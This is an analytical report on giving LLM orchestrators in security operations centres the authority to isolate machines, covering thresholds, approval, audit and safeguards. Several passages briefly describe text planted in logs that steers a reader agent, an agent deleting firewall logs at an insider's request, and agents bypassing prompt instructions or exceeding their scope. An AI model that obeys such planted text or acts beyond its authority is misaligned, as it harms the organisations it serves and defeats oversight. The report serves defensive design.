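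Many administrators blamed MACE Credential Revocation, a new Microsoft application. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* explains that it searches leaked data for users' password hashes (scrambled versions of their passwords) and marks the users it finds as high-risk. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator with a blocked account found that the application had arrived in the organisation's system at 05:00 on 19 April.

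Microsoft gave a different explanation. According to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft addresses Entra ID token logging issue alerts to protect users*, the company had logged users' sign-in tokens by mistake and then invalidated them as a precaution, which set off alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft dated these alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, later than the first reports. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* adds that customers received conflicting explanations, so the cause of the earliest lockouts is uncertain.

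If Microsoft's explanation is right, one protective measure produced the false evidence that triggered another. An administrator can easily unlock a single account, but this fault affected many accounts at once. A threshold calculated for one account at a time underestimates the harm when a single error locks many accounts. If the same false signal locks out 2,000 employees, the organisation loses more than 2,000 times the working time lost to a single lockout, because nobody is left to cover for colleagues and the administrators who could reverse the lockouts may be locked out too.

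The Illinois research centre's router also blocked legitimate systems, but its temporary blocks did much less damage. Fixed rules controlled the router, and Microsoft's explanation of the lockouts also involves ordinary software. Automated responses based on a language model's verdicts can fail in new ways, but how much damage they do still depends on what they can affect.

### The argument from speed

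The usual argument for automatic response is that attacks now move too fast for people to review them. Google Cloud (2026), for example, claims that triage at human speed is "obsolete". This argument justifies acting without review only if attackers do move faster than people can review, delay does more harm than error, the verdicts are accurate enough, and the SOC can undo its mistakes.

There is good evidence that some attackers move very fast. Breakout time is the period between an attacker's first access and the move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal groups' average breakout time fell to 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest was 27 seconds. According to the company's announcement of the figures, which also advertises its automated protection, data began to leave the network within four minutes in one intrusion.

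In the SOC that Li and colleagues studied, an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert. An analyst working at that speed could finish before an average breakout, which takes 29 minutes, but not before the fastest. The analyst would have to start almost at once, because the 29 minutes begin with the attacker's first access, not the alert. In a SOC with a long queue, most of the delay may come from waiting rather than from the review. Moving the most urgent alerts to the front would then save time and still leave the decision to people.

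CrowdStrike's average also describes criminal intrusions in which a person worked at a keyboard. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that the company's annual threat-hunting report counted only such intrusions until this year, when it added automated attacks. Trends across that change will be hard to interpret.

Google Cloud bases its claim on an even shorter time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In some attacks, one group breaks in and hands its access to another, which may then deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's malware or sets up its connection during the initial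 infection.

Even when attackers hand off access after 22 seconds, the damage may begin later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. In one of those cases, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first interactive activity, which would have been enough time for a person to investigate the first alert.

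If the limit were 22 seconds, most language models would also be too slow. CORTEX took a median of 2.5 minutes per alert, and automatic containment in Canale's simulation took a median of 8.9 minutes. Handling attacks that do damage within seconds requires fixed rules or prevention.

Many other intrusions are slow. Kutscher reports that the median time an intruder went undetected (dwell time) rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. Removing half an hour of review makes little difference if nobody notices the attack for two weeks. These figures may overstate detection times, because an organisation that stops an attack within minutes is less likely to hire Mandiant. Google also has a commercial interest in both findings, since it sells detection and response services.

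### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Speed matters only if an attacker can do serious damage before the review ends. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) gives an example based on assumed costs and one attack a month. Containing the attack within one minute costs $480 a month, nearly all of it for staff time, while containing it after ten minutes costs $12,905. The nine extra minutes cost as much as 155 false positives at $80 each.

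The $80 estimate covers triage and response work, but not the business that a needless containment interrupts. If each mistake also stopped $2,000 worth of work, the delay would cost about as much as six mistakes.

The threshold rule can account for human review. If a person will look at the case in half an hour, the choice is whether to act now or wait for the review. L is then the additional damage an attack would do in that half hour, and F is the harm a needless isolation would do before the reviewer reverses it.

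Suppose half an hour offline does the hospital 200 units of harm. If a slow attack would do 10 units of additional damage in that time, the threshold for acting immediately is 200 ÷ 210, or 95%. If ransomware would do 90, the threshold is 200 ÷ 290, or 69%. If the probability of an attack is 73%, the SOC should wait for the reviewer when the suspected attack is slow but isolate the server immediately when it is ransomware. The orchestrator therefore has to estimate both how likely an attack is and what kind it would be.

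### Faster containment, fewer attacks contained

Canale's simulation tested whether a language model's verdicts are accurate enough for automatic containment. It included 73 attacks and compared three policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the system immediately isolated the machine or account if the model called the alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the model called it benign, and sent the rest to a person. The third required a confidence of 0.95 before isolating anything.

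| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic policy was about 20 minutes faster than human review but contained little more than half as many attacks. Even if it had prevented all damage from the 17 attacks it contained, it would have prevented more damage overall only if the attacks people contained had, on average, already done nearly half of their damage by then. This comparison leaves out the harm from needless isolations. The human times also came from an assumed distribution of review delays, so they don't measure how fast analysts really are.

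Much of the loss probably came from alerts that the model wrongly closed, not from the isolations. A SOC could let the model isolate machines but leave every dismissal to a person. This would keep some of the speed without missing the attacks behind those alerts, though it would save analysts less time. Canale did not test this combination.

The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, of which two hit harmless activity, such as an engineer's work on an unrelated incident. With a stricter confidence requirement of 0.95, the system took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were needless. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, the stricter policy appears to have prevented one needless action and two justified ones. These numbers are too small to show whether the higher confidence made much difference.

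About seven in eight actions at 0.8 were justified, but the simulated company had 200 employees and 49 attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, there would be about one justified action a week and still about 14 needless ones, so only about 7% of actions would be justified. That is just above the finance laptop's threshold of 4.8% but far below the hospital server's.

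A SOC can undo a needless isolation only after somebody notices it. Under Canale's automatic policy, people review the alerts with uncertain verdicts, not the ones the model acted on. The engineer cut off by mistake would therefore probably have to report the problem, possibly without email and while still dealing with the original incident.

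## Oversight before an automated response is carried out

Before a SOC connects an orchestrator to tools that can isolate machines or disable accounts, it has to decide which actions need a person's approval. The orchestrator can have four levels of authority, shown here for the finance laptop.

| Degree of authority | What happens | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The orchestrator recommends isolation, and an analyst carries it out with the EDR software | The laptop stays connected |
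| Act after approval | The orchestrator prepares the isolation, and an analyst confirms it | The laptop stays connected |
| Act unless a person objects | The orchestrator announces that it will isolate the laptop in five minutes | The laptop goes offline |
| Act and report | The orchestrator isolates the laptop and then notifies an analyst | The laptop is already offline |

An automated response can either wait for a person's approval or go ahead unless a person objects. The two can look alike on an analyst's screen, since both show a proposed action and a button, but when nobody is watching, only the second acts. The SOC should choose between them by asking whether acting wrongly or failing to act would be worse. If the probability of an attack is 73% and nobody responds, the system should isolate the laptop, whose action threshold is 4.8%, but not the hospital server, whose threshold is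 80%.

### Levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published scale of autonomy for SOCs, adapted from the standard levels of driving automation. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, the system ranks alerts and recommends actions. At Level 2, it waits for approval before critical actions. At Level 3, it acts alone and involves analysts only in exceptional cases. At Level 4, analysts do little more than audit it and set policy. The scale has no separate level for systems that act unless a person objects.

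The example for Level 2 combines two degrees of authority. A SOAR platform starts isolating machines as soon as it detects malware, but waits for an analyst before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. This is sensible, and it shows that a single level can't describe a whole product. A SOC has to set the degree of authority for each combination of action and target.

The same level number can also mean different things in different scales. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to cybersecurity AI, has six levels based on the same driving standard. Its Level 4 still requires human oversight, while Level 4 in the SOC scale is full autonomy. The guide also distinguishes automation, which carries out predefined tasks, from autonomy, which adapts to circumstances. By that definition, a playbook that isolates laptops without human supervision has no autonomy, even though it has a lot of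 authority.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a system should have, on a scale from 0 to 1:

autonomy = 1 − (*λ*₁ × complexity + *λ*₂ × risk) × (1 − trust),

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. A fluent, overconfident system can therefore earn autonomy that its record doesn't justify. Suppose that a system scores 1 for explanation, 1 for certainty and only 0.4 for performance. With equal weights, its trust is 0.8. For an action with the maximum risk of 1 and a complexity of 0.5, and with both *λ* weights at 0.5, the formula gives an autonomy of 0.85, which is above the range for Level 3. The action threshold is a safer guide because it depends on the harm from each mistake and on a probability that the SOC can check against past cases.

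### What products do with their authority

In the example in Elastic's *Streamlining the Security Analyst Experience*, the system cuts the affected machine off the network and only then reports the attack to the analyst in a chat message. The analyst reviews the case, removes the malware and eventually reconnects the machine. The product can also work with less authority, for example when an analyst asks it which alerts to look at first or tells it to run a prepared workflow. Customers can configure the whole chain, from triage to isolation, to run automatically.

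Elastic describes the automatic version as having an analyst "in the loop", which many people take to mean that the analyst approves the action. Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* promotes containment at machine speed but also advises customers to require human approval for high-impact actions. These positions are compatible if isolating an ordinary machine is not a high-impact action, which each customer has to decide for its own machines.

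Microsoft's phishing agent, which Bono tested, also acts without approval when it closes reports of emails it classifies as harmless. This authority is easy to overlook because closing a report doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but a wrong closure can hide an attack.

Most SOCs seem to give AI less authority than the marketing suggests. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a security vendor's guide, reports a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Of the 40% whose SOCs already used AI, 13% limited it to read-only triage and 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions, and 13% also allowed medium-risk ones. These figures are rough, because another vendor commissioned the survey and 13% of this group is only about 13 respondents.

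### Approval, supervision and audit

People can check an automated response before it happens, while it is under way or afterwards, and each check catches different errors. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends all three.

| Check | Errors it can stop | Errors it cannot stop |
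|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | A needless isolation that the approver recognises as needless | Attacks that the orchestrator dismissed and never proposed to contain |
| Supervision during the action | Repeated errors, and damage that builds up over time | Harm in the first moments, before the supervisor notices |
| Audit after the action | Future errors with the same cause, including wrong dismissals | Harm that has already happened |

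Suppose a fault makes the orchestrator search the wrong time window, and it starts isolating laptops whose addresses previously belonged to an attacked machine. An approver who sees one request at a time may find each one plausible. A supervisor who sees 15 isolations in ten minutes will notice that something is wrong, even without knowing which ones are needless. An auditor can trace the fault to the time window and have an engineer correct it.

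Supervision requires a person with enough time to watch the system and a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the system itself. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A supervisor responsible for hundreds of actions an hour will mostly read about actions that have already been carried out, which is closer to auditing than to supervising.

An audit depends on records that the orchestrator can't alter. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. In their example, an insider asks a software-update agent with broad permission to write files to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. If an orchestrator could do the same, the SOC might lose the evidence of both the attack and the orchestrator's mistake.

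### Thirty seconds to approve

Approval is weakest when the approver has little time and sees only the model's account. Suppose a hospital server's EDR software raises an alert, and a threat-intelligence feed lists the address the server contacted. The network monitor recorded the connection but raised no alert. The orchestrator gives the analyst on duty 30 seconds to approve isolating the server. The analyst's screen shows only a recommendation to isolate it and a summary saying that two tools have linked it to a malicious address.

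The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the fact that the monitor raised no alert, and it does not show where the tools got their information. If the EDR alert and the feed match are independent, the probability of an attack is 73%. If the EDR software took the address from the same feed, the probability is 2.7%. Neither figure reaches the server's 80% threshold, so the analyst should refuse approval in both cases. But the summary makes approval look obviously right, and 30 seconds is at most a twentieth of the time analysts in Li and colleagues' study needed for a high-severity alert.

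An approval step improves decisions only if the approver rejects a larger share of the needless actions than of the justified ones. Suppose the tools are independent and the orchestrator makes 100 such requests, of which 73 involve a real attack. An analyst who can't tell justified requests from needless ones and approves 90% of each will allow about 66 justified isolations and 24 needless ones. The share of justified isolations is still 73%, so the approval step has only added delay. If the screen also linked to the raw traffic, and the analyst then rejected 60% of the needless requests and 5% of the justified ones, 86% of the approved isolations would be justified, which is high enough for isolating the server.

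The request should therefore show what each tool reported, whether it could observe the activity and where its information came from. It should also state what the action will interrupt and offer a milder option, such as blocking only the suspicious address. With the costs from the earlier example, that block is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 7.7% (5 ÷ 65). If the analyst thought the two tools were as likely to share a source as not, the probability of an attack would be about 38%, which justifies the block but not isolation. The block also gives the analyst time to investigate.

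### Safeguards outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce other limits that work even if the model is wrong and the approver is careless.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on allowed actions | The model misjudges the risk of an action | The people who wrote the rules may have misjudged it too |
| List of protected assets | The orchestrator treats a critical server like a laptop | New or renamed machines may be missing from the list |
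| Limit on actions per hour | One fault triggers hundreds of actions | A real attack may spread faster than the limit allows |
| Second independent source | One faulty tool triggers containment | Some attacks are visible to only one tool |
| Automatic expiry and rollback | Nobody notices a needless action | An attacker may regain access |
| Separate credentials for reading and acting | Text planted in a log leads the model to misuse its access | The model can still request a harmful action |
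| Trial period without execution | The SOC overestimates the orchestrator's accuracy | The trial doesn't show what the actions would disrupt |

Fixed rules should specify which actions the orchestrator may take, on which machines and for how long, and software outside the model should enforce them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. Instructions in the prompt are not enough, because agents may bypass them to reach their objectives, the agencies warn. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

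*Protected assets.* A list of protected machines can only be as complete as the organisation's inventory, and Mohsin and colleagues note that SOCs struggle to keep inventories complete. It is therefore safer to list the machines that the orchestrator may isolate and treat every other machine as protected. Then, if somebody forgets to register a new hospital server, the orchestrator still needs approval before isolating it.

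*Limits per hour.* If a false signal like the one behind the Entra lockouts affected 2,000 employees, and the SOC took three hours to find the cause, a limit of ten account lockouts an hour would hold the total to 30. The same limit on disconnecting laptops would be harmful if ransomware were spreading across 50 of them, because 40 would still be connected after the first hour. When the orchestrator reaches the limit, the software should call a person who can raise it.

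Requiring an independent feed match as well as an EDR alert before isolating the finance laptop would prevent more than 99% of the needless isolations, but analysts would have to deal with half of the attacks that the EDR detected.

To undo an action, the software must have recorded the previous settings before changing them. Some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be reliably undone, so it is better to quarantine a suspicious file. Automatic expiry suits temporary measures based on weak evidence, such as the Illinois router's blocks. If an attack is likely and nobody has reviewed the case by the end of the period, the software should refer it to a more senior person rather than reconnect the machine.

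The agencies suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In a SOC, each role would have separate credentials, so the Reader could read logs but not isolate anything. It could only send the Actuator a structured request that names the action, the target and the supporting records, and fixed rules would check each request. Without that check, an attacker could plant text in a log that causes the Reader to request the isolation of a healthy server, and the Actuator could carry it out.

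Users can also trigger responses indirectly. Vectra AI describes a flaw, published in August 2026, that let users who could write and test detection rules trigger responses on machines without permission to respond. The vendor has fixed it, and there is no record of an attacker using it. A SOC should therefore check both what each account can do itself and what it can cause other software to do.

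During a trial period, the system records each action it would have taken, and analysts independently decide whether it would have been justified. For the hospital server, 14 justified proposals in a row would give the SOC 95% confidence that at least 80% of such proposals are justified. If the orchestrator proposes to isolate a critical server once a month, collecting 14 proposals would take more than a year. The SOC could get results sooner by including laptops, but only if the orchestrator is as accurate on laptops as on servers.

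### A policy for the laptop and the server

The table combines the safeguards into a policy for the finance laptop and the hospital server. It uses the same hypothetical error rates and harms as before, and assumes that the three tools are independent and that the monitor recorded the traffic.

| Tools that indicate an attack | Probability of attack | Finance laptop | Hospital server |
|---|---|---|---|
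| Only one | 1.4% or less | Investigate | Investigate |
| Monitor and feed | 26% | Isolate | Block the address |
| EDR and monitor | 61% | Isolate | Block the address |
| EDR and feed | 73% | Isolate | Block the address |
| All three | 99.7% | Isolate | Block the address and request approval to isolate |

For the laptop, the policy is to isolate it when at least two independent tools indicate an attack. With these rates, this rule gives the same answer as the 4.8% threshold in every row, so the software doesn't have to calculate a probability for each alert. But engineers would have to recheck the rule if the rates changed. If attacks were ten times rarer, a monitor alert and a feed match without an EDR alert would mean only a 3.4% probability of an attack, too low to justify isolation.

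Among a million events, the rule would isolate laptops in 800 of the 1,000 attacks and in 348 benign cases. If a needless isolation does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 20, the total harm is 4,348 units. Isolating on every EDR alert would do 11,990 units of harm, and never isolating would do 20,000. These totals assume that analysts catch none of the attacks that don't trigger isolation, so they overstate the harm from all three options.

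The orchestrator notifies the employee and an analyst as soon as it isolates the laptop. If nobody has reviewed the case after four hours, it goes to the shift lead. The laptop stays offline in the meantime, because about 70% of these isolations would be justified.

On the server, the orchestrator may block one address for 30 minutes at a time and renew the block only while at least two tools still indicate an attack. Isolating the server requires approval from the SOC's shift lead and the hospital's duty manager. The manager may know less about the attack, but can find out whether staff could deliver laboratory results by phone. If phone delivery reduced the harm of a needless isolation from 400 units to 100, the threshold for isolating the server instead of only blocking the address would fall from 91% to 70%, and isolation would be justified even at a 73% probability of an attack. Approval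 can therefore be useful even if the approver can't judge better than the model whether the attack is real.

If nobody answers, the orchestrator keeps the block in place and calls the next person on the list. The hospital could agree to one exception in advance. If all three tools indicate an attack and the EDR software records files being rapidly encrypted, a fixed rule isolates the server after five minutes unless somebody objects. Ransomware can do enough damage within half an hour to make waiting riskier than isolating the server.

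The policy fails if two of the tools share a source, or if nobody knows whether the monitor recorded the traffic. The software counts tools that share a source as one and leaves out a monitor that has no record of the traffic. If it can't establish whether the tools share a source or whether the monitor recorded the traffic, it sends the case to an analyst without acting. The orchestrator can help by finding out what each tool relied on, as long as ordinary software checks the answer.

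### What official guidance and law require

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025) lists automatic containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, as a consideration rather than a recommendation. It does recommend that staff always be able to choose containment actions manually, instead of or in addition to automatic ones. It also advises organisations to consider how long each containment measure should last.

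The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), part of a set of guidance released with the US agency CISA, discusses fixed playbooks. It says automation can match the speed of automated attacks, but warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal activity for an incident and isolate it. It advises that SOAR is usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced security team. Such organisations would have even less reason to let a language model choose the response.

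The 2026 guidance on AI agents is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. Isolating a hospital server would not qualify as low-risk, though isolating one laptop might. The ransomware exception fits this advice better if a fixed rule triggers it, because people then chose the action and its conditions in advance. For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest agreement among several agents as well as human approval, but that agreement adds little if the agents use the same model or evidence.

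None of this guidance is binding in itself, whereas the EU's AI Act is law. Its Article 14, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. These provisions don't require a person to approve every action, so a system that acts without approval and then reports what it did could meet them if people can actually intervene.

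Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply to most SOC orchestrators, because they are unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, but its introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives an example of a system that isn't high-risk, one that monitors an energy grid's networks for intrusions.

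The monitoring system in that example only alerts staff and operates separately from the systems that control the grid, so the example doesn't settle the question for systems that act. An orchestrator that could disconnect a grid controller might still be "solely for cybersecurity", but its mistakes could interrupt the power supply. The Commission's page also refers to guidelines that are still in draft.

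Some security products might count as high-risk for other reasons. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that treats AI-based cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk. The obligations for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Vectra AI reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

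### Autonomy, approval or fixed rules

People who favour broad autonomy can argue that requiring human approval has drawbacks too. SANS's baseline SOC has ten staff for round-the-clock cover. If each works 40 hours a week, two or three are on duty at a time, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. If several machines need isolating at once, some requests will wait while the attacks continue. Human analysts also make mistakes, and they never investigate many of the alerts they receive. The uninvestigated share was about 28% at the average organisation in the survey that Vectra AI reports, and nearly half in SANS's 2025 survey. For a laptop that the SOC can reconnect within minutes, a few needless isolations may well be better than waiting for approval.

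This argument depends on the orchestrator being accurate and its errors being limited. In Canale's simulation, the automatic policy contained only about half as many attacks as human review, probably because the model wrongly closed alerts. A SOC that wants autonomy should therefore limit automatic action to isolating laptops. The argument is much weaker for servers, where one needless action can do more harm than a missed attack.

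The case for requiring approval for every consequential action is strongest when the approver knows something the tools can't report. An engineer may know that the strange traffic comes from tonight's migration, and a hospital manager may know that an operation is under way. A named approver also makes it clear who is responsible for the decision. But this works only if requests are rare. Five requests a day at 15 minutes each take 75 minutes, which a SOC can manage. At 200 a day, they would take 50 hours, so analysts would have to approve most of them after a glance.

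The remaining option is to let fixed rules trigger the response and limit the model to advice. Engineers can test such rules on past cases, an attacker can't get an exception through persuasion, and the rules run faster than a language model. The two-source rule for the laptop shows how much such rules can do when the tools' error rates are known. Vectra AI also cites a team at a large online platform that replaced unconstrained agents with a more tightly bounded design.

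Fixed rules can't interpret an unusual command line or recognise an attack that nobody anticipated. They can also act on harmless activity, as happened with the Illinois router and possibly the Entra lockouts. An advisory model would help with the cases that the rules don't cover, but its advice can influence the analyst who makes the decision, so its errors need to be measured even if it doesn't carry out the response itself.

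Given the current evidence, fixed rules are the best starting point for containment. Engineers can measure the rules' error rates before relying on them, while published tests of language models cover few automatic responses and mostly simulated attacks. If the model does better than the rules in a trial on a SOC's own alerts, the SOC can give it more authority over one type of action at a time, starting with reversible actions on ordinary laptops.
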